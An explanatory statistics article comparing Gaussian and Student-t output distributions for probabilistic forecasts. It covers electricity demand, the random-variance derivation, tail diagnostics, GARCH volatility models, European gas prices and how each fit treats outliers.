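# Choosing between Gaussian and Student-t output distributions for probabilistic forecasts

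## The distribution behind a forecast

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution over the values a future quantity might take, rather than a single number. Weather services, electricity grid operators, banks and retailers use such forecasts because many of their decisions depend less on the most likely outcome than on how far the actual outcome might be from it. In most methods, the user chooses a family of distributions in advance, and the method estimates the family's parameters from data. Two common choices are the Gaussian (or normal) distribution, the bell curve, and the Student-t distribution, which has a similar shape but gives more probability to extreme outcomes.

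### One evening's demand, forecast three ways

Suppose a grid operator wants to know how much electricity a region will use at six tomorrow evening. A point forecast is a single figure, such as 8,000 megawatts (MW). An interval forecast is a range with a probability, such as a 95% chance that demand will be between 7,412 and 8,588 MW. A full distribution gives the probability of any range, including the 10% chance that demand will exceed 8,384 MW. These invented numbers all come from a Gaussian with a mean of 8,000 MW and a standard deviation of 300 MW.

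Grid operators need more than a point forecast. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) issues three demand forecasts for each half-hour, at 10%, 50% and 90% "probability of exceedance". AEMO's *Demand Terms in EMMS Data Model* (2019) defines the 10% forecast as the value that 10% of actual demand figures should exceed. According to AEMO's *Load Forecasting* (2023), the 50% forecast is used to set generation targets for the day ahead, and both the 50% and 10% forecasts are used to calculate reserves for the rest of the week. AEMO gets the 10% and 90% forecasts by multiplying the 50% forecast by scaling factors worked out from past loads and past forecasts. The three forecasts don't determine how likely demand is to exceed the 10% forecast by another 500 MW.

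The *cumulative distribution* F(y) is the probability that the outcome is at most y, so it rises from 0 to 1 as y increases. The *density* f(y) is the slope of F, or probability per unit. In the example, the density at 8,000 MW is about 0.00133 per MW, so the chance that demand falls in a 10 MW band around 8,000 MW is roughly 1.3%. A *quantile* is the value of y at which F(y) reaches a given probability. The 90% quantile, where F(y) = 0.9, is 8,384 MW here, which is AEMO's 10% exceedance level. A central 95% *prediction interval* runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile.

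*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) points out that point forecasts, intervals and quantiles can all be derived from the full distribution. The full distribution cannot be recovered from a point forecast, since a mean of 8,000 MW is compatible with a standard deviation of 30 or of 3,000. A forecaster can also predict a few quantiles without choosing a distribution family. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) does this for hourly demand up to a week ahead, expressly to avoid a distributional assumption. A formula for the whole distribution requires such an assumption.

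### The two formulas

The Gaussian density has two parameters, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ:

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Once those two are set, so is everything else, down to the probability of a once-in-a-century peak. The Student-t density has three parameters, a location μ, a scale s and the degrees of freedom ν:

$$f(y)=\frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{\nu+1}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{\nu}{2}\right)\sqrt{\pi\nu}\,s}\left[1+\frac{1}{\nu}\left(\frac{y-\mu}{s}\right)^2\right]^{-\frac{\nu+1}{2}}$$

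Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers, and the fraction in front only makes the total area equal 1. The location μ sets the curve's centre, and the scale s sets its width. Smaller degrees of freedom ν give heavier tails. As ν grows, the bracket and its exponent tend to exp(−(y−μ)²/2s²), which gives the Gaussian.

The scale of a Student-t is easy to confuse with its standard deviation. With scale s and ν degrees of freedom, the standard deviation is s√(ν/(ν−2)), which exists only for ν above 2. At ν = 4 it is s√2, so a standard deviation of 300 MW requires a scale of about 212 MW. At ν = 1 the mean does not exist either, although the curve still has a well-defined centre.

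The table compares the two distributions on the demand example, both with a mean of 8,000 MW and a standard deviation of 300 MW. Each entry is the approximate chance that demand lands in a 10 MW band around the value on the left, calculated as the density times 10.

| Demand | Standard deviations from centre | Gaussian | Student-t, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 MW | 0 | 1 in 75 | 1 in 57 |
| 8,300 MW | 1 | 1 in 124 | 1 in 156 |
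| 8,600 MW | 2 | 1 in 556 | 1 in 882 |
| 8,900 MW | 3 | 1 in 6,770 | 1 in 4,010 |
| 9,200 MW | 4 | 1 in 224,000 | 1 in 13,700 |

The heavy-tailed Student-t puts more probability in the middle and far out in the tails than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation, and less in between. At 9,200 MW, its density is about 16 times the Gaussian's.

The gap keeps widening because the Gaussian density decays exponentially in the squared distance from the centre, while the Student-t density approaches a power law. Going from 4 to 8 standard deviations divides the Gaussian density by e²⁴, or about 26 billion. Far from the centre, the 1 in the Student-t's bracket becomes negligible, and the density is nearly proportional to the distance raised to the power −(ν+1). With ν = 4, the same move from 4 to 8 standard deviations divides the density by about 26, and doubling the distance never divides it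 by more than 2⁵ = 32.

### Where the parameters come from

In most current forecasting models, the distribution family is fixed, but the model computes new values of μ and σ for each forecast from recent history, the time of day, the weather and other inputs. In a neural network, the final layer, called the *output head*, computes them. An early and much-copied design comes from *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017), a recurrent network that Amazon researchers built for problems such as retail demand. Its head computes the mean as a weighted sum of the network's internal values plus a constant. It computes the standard deviation the same way, then applies the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), to make the result positive.

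A Student-t head needs one more output than a Gaussian head, for the degrees of freedom ν. In *A Primer on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs) for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Vaca-Rubio, Pereira and colleagues (2025) put both heads on the same networks and set ν to 2 plus a softplus, so that the standard deviation always exists. *Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules* (2026), which tracks the ageing of electronic components, allows any positive ν and treats its value in each operating cycle as a sign of how reliable that cycle's data are.

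Rasul, Ashok and colleagues (2023) trained Lag-Llama, a single transformer (the architecture behind language models), on 7,965 time series from fields including energy, transport and economics, so that it could forecast series it had never seen. Its head outputs the degrees of freedom, mean and scale of a Student-t distribution for the next time step. To forecast further ahead, the model draws a value from that distribution, appends it to the history and repeats; many such runs give the spread of possible futures. Rasul and colleagues chose the Student-t to keep the model simple, because more expressive distributions risked making training harder. The presence of a Student-t head in a well-known model is therefore weak evidence that its data had Student-t errors.

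A GAMLSS (generalised additive model for location, scale and shape) can predict a distribution's parameters without a neural network, using a separate regression equation for each parameter. *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (2026) uses models of this kind with a Student-t distribution to forecast day-ahead electricity prices, which are heavy-tailed, and fits a separate model to each hour of the day.

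Training is much the same in all these cases. For each past outcome, take the density that the forecast gave to the value that actually occurred, and take minus its logarithm. This is the *log score*, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make its average as low as possible:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log f(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here xᵢ stands for the inputs available when forecast i was made. For a Gaussian, each term of the sum is log σ + (y−μ)²/2σ², plus a constant. A larger σ reduces the penalty for a miss but increases log σ for every forecast, so training fits σ to the typical size of the errors. The Student-t replaces the squared penalty with ((ν+1)/2)·log(1 + (y−μ)²/(νs²)), which grows far more slowly for large misses. The log score is also a standard measure for comparing finished forecasts, as is the CRPS (continuous ranked probability score). Lower is better for both.

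### A Student-t from Gaussian noise

The Student-t did not start out as a model of wild data. Student was the pen name of William Sealy Gosset, who worked at the Guinness brewery in Dublin, and Student (1908), in *The Probable Error of a Mean*, was concerned with experiments that nobody could easily repeat. A few results then had to supply both the average and the only indication of how variable the results were. The usual practice was to compute the standard deviation of the sample and treat it as the true one. Student showed that with few observations this gives "a false feeling of security". For samples of ten from a Gaussian population, he put the odds that the true mean lies no more than 1.3 sample standard deviations above the sample mean at about 7,000 to 1 on the normal curve, and at about 550 to 1 in reality. (The first figure looks like a slip. Recomputing it gives about 3,400 to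 1, which still leaves the normal curve badly overconfident.)

The same reasoning applies to forecasting the next observation. Suppose n past forecast errors all come from one Gaussian with unknown mean and unknown standard deviation σ, and let m and d be the sample mean and standard deviation. The gap between the next error and m has variance σ²(1 + 1/n), where σ² comes from the new error and σ²/n from estimating the mean. Dividing the gap by σ√(1 + 1/n) would give a standard Gaussian, but we have to use d in place of σ. By chance, d is sometimes too small, which makes the ratio large even when the gap is ordinary. The ratio therefore follows a Student-t with ν = n − 1 degrees of freedom, and the right forecast for the next error is a Student-t with the same ν, location m and scale d√(1 + 1/n).

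Suppose the 300 MW in the demand example came from only five past errors: +500, −300, −100, −100 and 0 MW. Their mean is 0. Their squares add up to 360,000, which divided by n − 1 = 4 gives 90,000, so d is 300 MW. The scale is 300 × √1.2 ≈ 329 MW, with ν = 4. The 97.5% quantile of a standard Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom is 2.776, compared with 1.96 for the Gaussian. The 95% interval is 8,000 ± 912 MW, whereas a Gaussian that treats d as the exact standard deviation gives ± 588 MW. Because 588 is only 1.79 times the Student-t scale of 329, intervals built the Gaussian way would contain the outcome about 85% of the time.

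This justification for a Student-t weakens quickly as data accumulate. With thirty errors and the same d, the half-width falls to 624 MW, about 6% more than the Gaussian's. For a network trained on millions of observations, the justification almost disappears. If a Student-t still fits the network's errors better than a Gaussian, the cause is in the noise, for instance a variance that changes from one occasion to the next, and more data will not remove it.

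### What the choice is between

Judging a distribution family requires a definition of a good forecast. The usual one, from *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007), is the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. *Calibration* is agreement between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so outcomes should land inside 95% intervals about 95% of the time and below the 10% quantile about 10% of the time. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, whatever the outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, the state of the weather varies from day to day with variance 1, and the outcome varies around that state, also with variance 1. A forecaster who sees the state can issue 95% intervals of ± 1.96 around it. One who ignores it and forecasts the long-run distribution every day needs ± 2.77. Both forecasters' intervals contain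 95% of outcomes, but only the first forecaster gives information specific to the next day.

*Misspecification* means that the true distribution lies outside the family the model can produce. The Student-t family has the Gaussian as its limit, so with enough data it should do almost as well as the Gaussian when errors are Gaussian. Its extra parameter, ν, can still be hard to estimate, because the information about it comes largely from rare outcomes. Both families are also symmetric with a single peak, and some quantities have distributions that are neither. *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting* (Ciarreta, Muniain and Zarraga, 2026) forecasts Spanish electricity prices from 2020 to 2024. Its best probabilistic forecasts came from a four-parameter family in which every parameter varied with the inputs, and this family beat the Gaussian, particularly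 in the tails.

The distribution family closest to the truth is not always the best one to train with. *Rethinking Likelihood distributions* (2026) compared Gaussian and Student-t likelihoods in Bayesian neural networks and found that the likelihood did not strictly have to match the noise that generated the data to give the best predictions. On its two real datasets, the Student-t gave lower CRPS and absolute error, though the Gaussian sometimes had lower squared error.

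Vaca-Rubio and colleagues used the 99% quantile of each head's forecast to decide how much satellite capacity to set aside each hour. In their better network, the Student-t head saved over half of the capacity that a fixed maximum would reserve, while the Gaussian head saved about 30% but ran short much less often. The Student-t had the better CRPS (185 against 195), but its 90% intervals caught only 33% of outcomes, compared with 84% for the Gaussian. Heavy tails probably don't explain this, because the Student-t's 50% intervals caught just 13%, so the whole distribution was too narrow or off centre. Overfitting seems more likely, since each satellite beam had about two weeks of training data, and the result is therefore weak evidence about Student-t heads in general.

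A forecaster has three options for the output distribution. The Gaussian is simple, with only a width to estimate besides its center, but it gives almost no probability to large misses. The Student-t allows for them, but it adds a third parameter that the data may barely determine. The third option is to use neither, when the outcomes are lopsided or have more than one peak. The right choice depends on how the errors behave, how much data there is to show that behavior, and whether the middle or the tail of the distribution matters more for the decision.

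## Judging whether forecast errors are heavy-tailed

Raw forecast errors are a poor guide to the right output distribution. A miss of 600 MW is ordinary on an evening when the model forecast a standard deviation of 300 MW, and alarming on a quiet night when it forecast 100 MW. The first step is therefore to divide each error by the standard deviation that the model forecast for that occasion:

$$z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

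The two misses become z = 2 and z = 6. If the forecasts are Gaussian and correct, these *standardised errors* all follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, however much σ varies between forecasts. The errors should come from a period outside the training data, because an overfitted network's errors on its training data are misleadingly small.

### Plots, counts and kurtosis

A *quantile-quantile plot* (QQ plot) compares the standardised errors with a Gaussian by plotting the i-th smallest of n errors against the Gaussian quantile at probability (i − 0.5)/n. With 1,000 errors, the largest is plotted against the 99.95% quantile, 3.29. Correct Gaussian forecasts give points close to the diagonal. A straight line steeper than the diagonal means that σ is too small throughout, though the errors may still be Gaussian in shape. Heavy tails bend the ends of the line, downwards on the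 left and upwards on the right. For a Student-t with ν = 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the points rise more slowly than the diagonal in the middle, cross it near ±2 and then move away from it quickly. The 99% quantile of this Student-t is 2.65, compared with 2.33 for the Gaussian, and its 99.9% quantile is 5.07, compared with 3.09.

Comparing the tails of a Gaussian and a Student-t is misleading if their standard deviations differ. *Doubly Robust Adaptive Conformal Inference for Causal Effects Under Temporal Dependence* (2026) fits a Student-t with ν = 2.5 to standardised errors from high-frequency futures returns and describes it as much better than the Gaussian in the tails. Yet the 1% quantile is −2.50 for the data, −2.33 for the Gaussian and −5.35 for the fitted Student-t. The Student-t figure assumes a scale of 1, which at ν = 2.5 means a standard deviation of 2.24. The ratio of the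 1% quantile to the 5% quantile doesn't depend on scale. It is 1.68 for the data, 1.41 for a Gaussian, 2.09 for a Student-t with ν = 2.5 and 1.67 for one with ν = 5. The errors therefore have heavier tails than a Gaussian, but much lighter tails than the fitted Student-t.

Counting large errors is cruder than a plot and easier to judge. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, give the Gaussian chance of a loss beyond 3 standard deviations as 1 day in 741, and beyond 4 as 1 day in about 31,560. Counting misses in both directions doubles the chances. A year of hourly demand forecasts has 8,760 errors, and the expected counts are:

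| Size of error | Gaussian | Student-t, ν = 8 | Student-t, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond 3 standard deviations | 24 | 75 | 116 |
| Beyond 4 standard deviations | 0.6 | 15 | 42 |

All three distributions have the same standard deviation. The count of errors beyond 4 separates them better, and five or more would be strong evidence against the Gaussian if they came from separate occasions. Hourly errors often don't, because one badly forecast heatwave can produce a dozen such errors, so counting episodes as well as hours is useful.

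Sometimes a single error is enough to show that forecast errors are heavy-tailed. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, whose partners called their loss a 10-standard-deviation event. A Gaussian gives such a loss a probability of about 1 in 10²³, while a Student-t with ν = 2 and the same scale gives it 1 in 203. Even someone who had put the odds of the Student-t at one in a billion should have switched to it after that loss.

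*Kurtosis*, the average of z⁴ divided by the square of the average of z², measures tail weight, but its sample value is unreliable when the tails are heavy. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian, and people usually quote the excess over 3. For a Student-t, the excess is 6/(ν − 4) when ν is above 4 and infinite when ν is 4 or less. A sample always gives a finite figure, so for heavy-tailed data the figure depends mostly on the largest few errors and the number of errors. For example, adding one error of 10 standard deviations to 999 errors with exactly Gaussian kurtosis raises the excess from 0 to nearly 8. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives 3 to 10 as the typical excess for daily financial returns, but warns that the fourth moment may not exist, in which case those figures don't estimate any true value.

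### A Gaussian with a random variance

The Student-t arises whenever a Gaussian has a variance that is itself random in a particular way. Suppose each outcome is Gaussian around μ, but its variance takes a new random value every time. Write w for one over the variance, and let w follow a gamma distribution with shape ν/2 and rate νs²/2, so that its mean is 1/s². The density of the outcome is the average of the Gaussian densities over all values of w:

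$$f(y)\propto\int_0^\infty \underbrace{w^{1/2}e^{-w(y-\mu)^2/2}}_{\text{Gaussian}}\;\underbrace{w^{\nu/2-1}e^{-w\nu s^2/2}}_{\text{gamma}}\;dw$$

Collecting the powers of w and the exponents gives

$$f(y)\propto\int_0^\infty w^{\frac{\nu+1}{2}-1}\exp\!\left(-\frac{w}{2}\left[\nu s^2+(y-\mu)^2\right]\right)dw$$

An integral of the form ∫wᵃ⁻¹e⁻ᵇʷdw equals Γ(a)/bᵃ. Here a is (ν+1)/2 and b is half the square bracket, so

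$$f(y)\propto\left[\nu s^2+(y-\mu)^2\right]^{-\frac{\nu+1}{2}}\propto\left[1+\frac{1}{\nu}\left(\frac{y-\mu}{s}\right)^2\right]^{-\frac{\nu+1}{2}}$$

which is the Student-t with location μ, scale s and ν degrees of freedom. In the demand example, with ν = 4 and an overall standard deviation of 300 MW, the standard deviation on a particular evening lies between about 138 and 503 MW nine times out of ten. Very large misses come mostly from the evenings with a large variance.

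The need for a Student-t depends on whether the forecaster can tell high-variance evenings from low-variance ones in advance. If the weather forecast identified each evening's variance exactly, the right forecast would always be a Gaussian, with a width that varied from evening to evening, and the standardised errors would be Gaussian too. If nothing identified the variance, the right forecast would be the same Student-t every evening. The *unconditional* distribution pools all occasions, while the *conditional* distribution is for a single occasion, given everything known beforehand. Only heavy conditional tails justify a Student-t head on a model that already forecasts σ well.

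*Nonlinear and Heavy-Tailed Predictability in Transition-Energy Financial Markets* (2026) justifies Student-t errors with QQ plots and Jarque–Bera tests of the returns. The Jarque–Bera test combines skewness and kurtosis. These checks don't establish that the forecast errors are heavy-tailed, because returns drawn from a Gaussian with changing variance would fail them too.

### What a volatility model removes

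In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, explained a fund's losses by "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Dowd and colleagues calculated that a Gaussian would produce one such day in about 10¹³⁵ years. The fact that the days were consecutive is as informative as the size of the moves. Independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution would scatter the extreme days, whereas a σ that stays fixed while markets become turbulent produces them in clusters.

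GARCH models (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) forecast the variance from its own past. In the simplest version, the variance forecast for day t is

$$h_t=\omega+\alpha\,\varepsilon_{t-1}^2+\beta\,h_{t-1}$$

where ε is the previous day's error and ω, α and β are constants that the user estimates. Bollerslev (1987), in *A Conditionally Heteroskedastic Time Series Model for Speculative Prices*, estimated α = 0.057 and β = 0.921 for daily changes in the dollar–pound exchange rate. With those values, a 5-standard-deviation day in a calm period raises the next day's standard deviation by 54%, and the extra variance takes about 31 trading days to halve.

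Earlier GARCH-type models had Gaussian errors and a changing variance, while other studies had fitted a Student-t with a constant variance. Either can produce heavy unconditional tails. Bollerslev combined the two to test which was needed, and interpreted the Student-t through the random-variance argument, in which the actual variance is the GARCH forecast plus an unpredictable part. For the pound, on 1,245 daily prices from 1980 to 1985, both were needed. Replacing the Student-t errors with Gaussian ones gave a likelihood-ratio statistic (twice the loss in log-likelihood) of 41, against a 5% threshold of about 2.7. Keeping the Student-t but fixing the variance gave a statistic of 65. The GARCH step removed nearly all detectable clustering in the squared errors, but the kurtosis fell only from 4.81 to 4.63, and the estimated ν was about 8.

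Changing variance can explain most of the excess kurtosis in stock index returns. *Gaussian Boundary Inference in a Hypergeometric Heavy-Tailed Family* (2026) fits a GARCH model to daily S&P 500 returns from June 2021 to June 2026. Excess kurtosis falls from 6.54 in the returns to 1.56 in the standardised errors. Tests still reject normality, partly because the errors are skewed towards losses. A Student-t has the best average log score of the four distributions the paper compares, but its 0.1% quantile is −4.05, compared with −4.70 in the data. The −4.70 figure rests on one or two of the 1,255 days.

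Rama Cont's 2001 list of regularities in financial returns, reproduced in *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (2023), includes tails that become lighter after volatility correction but remain heavy. *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* (2025) finds the same over a much longer record. Results for individual stocks are less consistent. *Stylized facts of the Indian Stock Market* (2019) finds no effect of GARCH on the estimated tail index. *Study of Stylized Facts in Stock Market Data* (2023) finds lighter tails after GARCH for most stocks in Canada, South Africa and Turkey, but for far fewer in India, Chile, Indonesia and Thailand. One plausible reason is that a company's worst days often follow news that past volatility does not predict. Tail index estimates also depend on few observations, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

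Whether errors are heavy-tailed also depends on the time scale. According to the textbook chapter *Stylized facts*, a Gaussian may fit weekly or monthly returns reasonably well after volatility correction, apart from asymmetry, but not daily returns. However, Bollerslev rejected Gaussian errors at the 1% level for all five monthly US stock indices he tested.

The remaining tail weight can also change over time. *Time-Varying Tails* (2026) tracks it in the standardised errors of a GARCH model and finds that it varies like that of a Student-t whose ν ranges from about 3 to 7. The changes are slow and do not coincide with financial crises, so a single ν averages over periods with different risks.

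### Faults, real extremes and level shifts

A standardised error of −8 may come from a broken meter, a storm that cut off half a region, or the first hour of a permanent change. A forecaster can't tell which from the number alone, and each cause needs a different response.

The forecaster should correct or delete recording errors, because they are not outcomes. Identifying them takes evidence other than size, such as a neighbouring meter that shows nothing unusual, because deleting whatever looks too large removes the tail being judged. Assembling the data can also introduce faults. *Contemporaneous Transmission Networks and Systemic Risk in European Banking* (2026) combines daily share prices for 51 banks in sixteen countries. If one exchange closes for a holiday and the dataset keeps only dates common to all, the next "daily" return elsewhere can cover several sessions. The study therefore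 drops intervals that contain a skipped trading weekday. Without that screen, the tails of a fitted Student-t would partly reflect public holidays.

Rare real events belong in the data because they are the reason to consider a Student-t. In a volatility model, it also matters whether they affect later days. *FinStressTS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated financial series, includes both heavy-tailed shocks that raise the next day's variance and one-off outliers that leave it unchanged. A fitted GARCH model raises its next-day variance forecast equally after a shock or an outlier of the same size. With Bollerslev's estimates for the pound, a false reading of 10 standard deviations would multiply the next day's forecast standard deviation by 2.6.

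A level shift can look much like heavy tails. Suppose a smelter that takes 1,500 MW closes for good, and the demand model needs two days to adjust. With σ at 300 MW, the 48 hourly errors centre on z = −5, and about 40 of them lie beyond 4 standard deviations. A Student-t with ν = 4 would produce about as many in a whole year. A plot of z against time shows the difference, because the errors from the closure are consecutive and have the same sign. The level should be changed, for instance with a variable that switches on at the closure, because a heavier tail would leave the forecasts centred 1,500 MW too high.

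### European gas prices

In *Distributional modeling and forecasting of natural gas prices*, Berrisch and Ziel (2022) tried to model changing variance and heavy tails together. They used daily prices from January 2011 to March 2020 at the Title Transfer Facility, a major European gas hub, for gas delivered the next day (day-ahead) and over the next month (month-ahead). The largest one-day fall in the day-ahead price was about 24 times the standard deviation of daily changes. A Student-t fitted to the raw changes had ν = 2.26 for day-ahead and 2.86 for month-ahead, not far above 2, the value at or below which the distribution has no finite variance.

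The day-ahead model forecasts the price from a smoothed recent level, the price a year earlier, and the prices of coal, carbon permits and electricity. The month-ahead model starts from the last price and adds carbon, oil, temperature and a risk premium that shrinks through the month. On the first trading day of a month, when the contract switches to a new delivery month, it starts instead from the previous day's price for delivery two months ahead. Both models use a GARCH variant that forecasts the standard deviation rather than the variance, which limits the influence of very large errors. The day-ahead model raises this standard deviation on Mondays, and the month-ahead model raises it on the first trading day of the month. The errors follow a Student-t distribution that allows skewness.

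The three benchmarks were ARIMA, a linear model of the price's own past; a vector autoregression (VAR), which models gas and oil prices jointly; and a random forest, which averages 500 decision trees. Berrisch and Ziel ran each once with Gaussian errors and once with Student-t errors, keeping the spread constant. They re-estimated every model as data accumulated and forecast one day ahead on more than 1,000 days for each product. The table gives each model's CRPS (lower is better) and includes a version of their own model with σ held constant.

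| Model | Day-ahead | Month-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Gaussian | 0.4361 | 0.3502 |
| Random forest, Student-t | 0.4523 | 0.3603 |
| ARIMA, Gaussian | 0.3466 | 0.2349 |
| ARIMA, Student-t | 0.3324 | 0.2371 |
| VAR, Gaussian | 0.3386 | 0.2336 |
| VAR, Student-t | 0.3252 | 0.2356 |
| Berrisch and Ziel, constant σ | 0.3053 | 0.2205 |
| Berrisch and Ziel, full model | 0.2834 | 0.2126 |

Berrisch and Ziel's full model has a CRPS 13% below that of the best benchmark for day-ahead prices and 9% below for month-ahead prices. They attribute the gains mainly to modelling volatility and heavy tails, but their tables support the volatility explanation better. The best day-ahead benchmark already had Student-t errors, so the 13% gain doesn't come from replacing Gaussian errors. Switching the benchmarks from Gaussian to Student-t errors cut the day-ahead CRPS by about 4% for ARIMA and the VAR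 but raised it for the random forest. For month-ahead prices, the switch made all three slightly worse.

Modelling volatility accounts for about half of the day-ahead gain in CRPS and over a third of the month-ahead gain, since holding σ constant raises the CRPS by 7.7% and 3.7% respectively. Much of the rest comes from better central forecasts. Without the first-trading-day adjustment to its price forecast, the month-ahead model has a CRPS of 0.2276, not far from that of the best benchmark.

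The errors are still heavy-tailed after the volatility modelling, but much less so, with ν estimated at 6.4 for day-ahead and 6.9 for month-ahead. It is unclear how much the heavy tails contribute to forecast accuracy, because Berrisch and Ziel did not report a version of their model with Gaussian errors and the same changing σ.

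## How outliers act on a Gaussian fit and a Student-t fit

The output distribution affects where a forecast is centred as well as how heavy its tails are. Training sets μ by lowering the average log score, and a single outcome far from μ changes that average very differently under a Gaussian than under a Student-t.

### The pull of one error

Let z be the error divided by the width parameter, which is σ for the Gaussian and s for the Student-t. The parts of the two log scores that depend on μ are z²/2 and ((ν+1)/2)·log(1 + z²/ν). Their derivatives with respect to z give the strength with which an outcome pulls μ towards itself during training:

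$$\text{Gaussian: } z \qquad\qquad \text{Student-t: } \frac{(\nu+1)\,z}{\nu+z^2}$$

In a Gaussian fit, the pull of an error grows in proportion to its size, without limit. In a Student-t fit, the pull is nearly proportional for small errors, peaks at z = √ν and then falls towards zero. With ν = 5, the peak is 1.34, at z = 2.24. An error of z = 10 has a pull of 10 in the Gaussian fit but only 0.57 in the Student-t fit, the same as an error of z = 0.5 has there.

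The gradient of the log score with respect to the logarithm of the width is z² − 1 for the Gaussian and ν(z² − 1)/(ν + z²) for the Student-t. Both distributions widen when |z| is above 1 and narrow when it is below 1. As errors grow, the Student-t gradient levels off at ν, whereas its gradient for the centre falls back towards zero. The table gives both gradients for ν = 5.

| Error z | Pull on centre, Gaussian | Pull on centre, Student-t | Push on width, Gaussian | Push on width, Student-t |
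|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 | −0.75 | −0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.29 | 8 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 24 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.57 | 99 | 4.71 |

Barron (2017), in *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function*, arranges common training losses in one family according to how an error's pull on the fit changes as the error gets large. If the pull keeps growing, as with squared error, minimising the loss gives the mean. If it levels off, the result is close to the median. If it weakens again, which statisticians call "redescending", the result moves towards a local mode, a nearby peak in the data. The Student-t with ν = 1 is one of the redescending cases.

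A Kalman smoother estimates the path of a changing quantity from noisy measurements taken before and after each moment. In *Robust and Trend-Following Student's t-Kalman Smoothers*, Aravkin, Burke and Pillonetto (2013) compared a Gaussian smoother with one that used a Student-t with ν = 4 for the measurement noise. They simulated 100 measurements of a sine wave, 1,000 times. With clean data, both smoothers had a median squared error of 0.04. When about a tenth of the measurements had a noise variance of 100 instead of 0.25, the Gaussian error rose to 1.3 and the Student-t error stayed at 0.04. When half of them did, the Gaussian error was 7.7 and the Student-t error was 0.09.

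### Fitting by repeated weighting

At the best μ, the pulls of all the outcomes cancel. The Student-t pull is z multiplied by a weight

$$a=\frac{\nu+1}{\nu+z^2}$$

so the condition is that the weighted errors aᵢ(yᵢ − μ) add up to zero, which makes μ a weighted average. The same step for the width gives a weighted variance:

$$\mu=\frac{\sum_i a_i\,y_i}{\sum_i a_i}\qquad\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,(y_i-\mu)^2$$

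For a Gaussian, every weight is 1, and these are the ordinary mean and variance. For a Student-t, the weights depend on μ and s, so the equations can't be solved in one step. The usual method starts from a guess, computes the weights, recomputes μ and s, and repeats until the values settle. This is an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, and no round makes the fit worse. *Robust Regression with Student's T* (2026) credits a 1989 paper by Lange, Little and Taylor with the general maximum-likelihood framework for models with Student-t errors.

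The weights follow from treating the Student-t as a Gaussian with a random variance. Given an outcome y, the reciprocal of the unknown variance has a gamma distribution with shape (ν+1)/2 and rate [νs² + (y−μ)²]/2. Its mean, the shape divided by the rate, is a/s². An outcome far from the centre probably came from a Gaussian with a large variance, so it gives little information about where the centre is.

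Hasannasab, Hertrich and colleagues (2020), in *Alternatives to the EM Algorithm for ML-Estimation*, derive the equations for outcomes with several dimensions and show that the weights average exactly 1 at the solution, so ordinary outcomes gain the weight that outliers lose.

Training a neural network with a Student-t head applies the same weights to the outcomes without running this procedure explicitly. For each outcome, the gradient with respect to μ is the Gaussian gradient for the same width, multiplied by a.

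### Six values, one of them 160

The values 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 and 160 have a mean of 110. Their squared deviations from the mean add up to 3,010, and dividing by 6 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 22.4. The fitted Gaussian is centred above five of the six values.

For a Student-t with ν = 4, start from μ = 100 and s = 2. The standardised errors are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 30, and the weights are 1, 1.18, 1.25, 1.18, 1 and 0.0055. The five ordinary values balance around 100, so the new centre is

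$$\mu=100+\frac{0.0055\times 60}{5.61}\approx 100.06$$

The outlier affects the width s more than the centre μ. In the weighted variance, the value 160 contributes 0.0055 × 60² ≈ 20 to a total of about 30, so s rises to 2.2 in this round. The larger s reduces the outlier's standardised error, so its weight then rises too. Repeating both updates until they converge gives μ = 100.17 and s = 3.33.

| Fit | Centre | Width parameter | 95% interval |
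|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 110.0 | σ = 22.4 | 66.1 to 153.9 |
| Student-t, ν = 4, one step with s held at 2 | 100.06 | s = 2 | 94.5 to 105.6 |
| Student-t, ν = 4, centre and scale both fitted | 100.17 | s = 3.33 | 90.9 to 109.4 |

The interval from the full Student-t fit is about a fifth as wide as the Gaussian's. Without the 160, the same Student-t would have a scale of 1.30 and the Gaussian a standard deviation of 1.41. So this one outlier multiplies the Student-t scale by about 2.6 and the Gaussian standard deviation by about 16.

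If the last value were 1,600, perhaps because someone typed an extra zero, the Gaussian would have a mean of 350 and a standard deviation of 559, while the Student-t would have a centre of 100.01 and a scale of 3.4. The further out the value is, the less it moves the Student-t centre, and a value of 160 already raises the scale almost as much as any larger value could.

A wider scale gives less protection against outliers. Going from s = 2 to s = 3.33 nearly triples the weight on 160, which moves the centre from 100.06 to 100.17. *Occasionally Misspecified* (2023) warns of this effect when a method estimates location and scale together, since a large fitted scale has much the same effect as a large ν.

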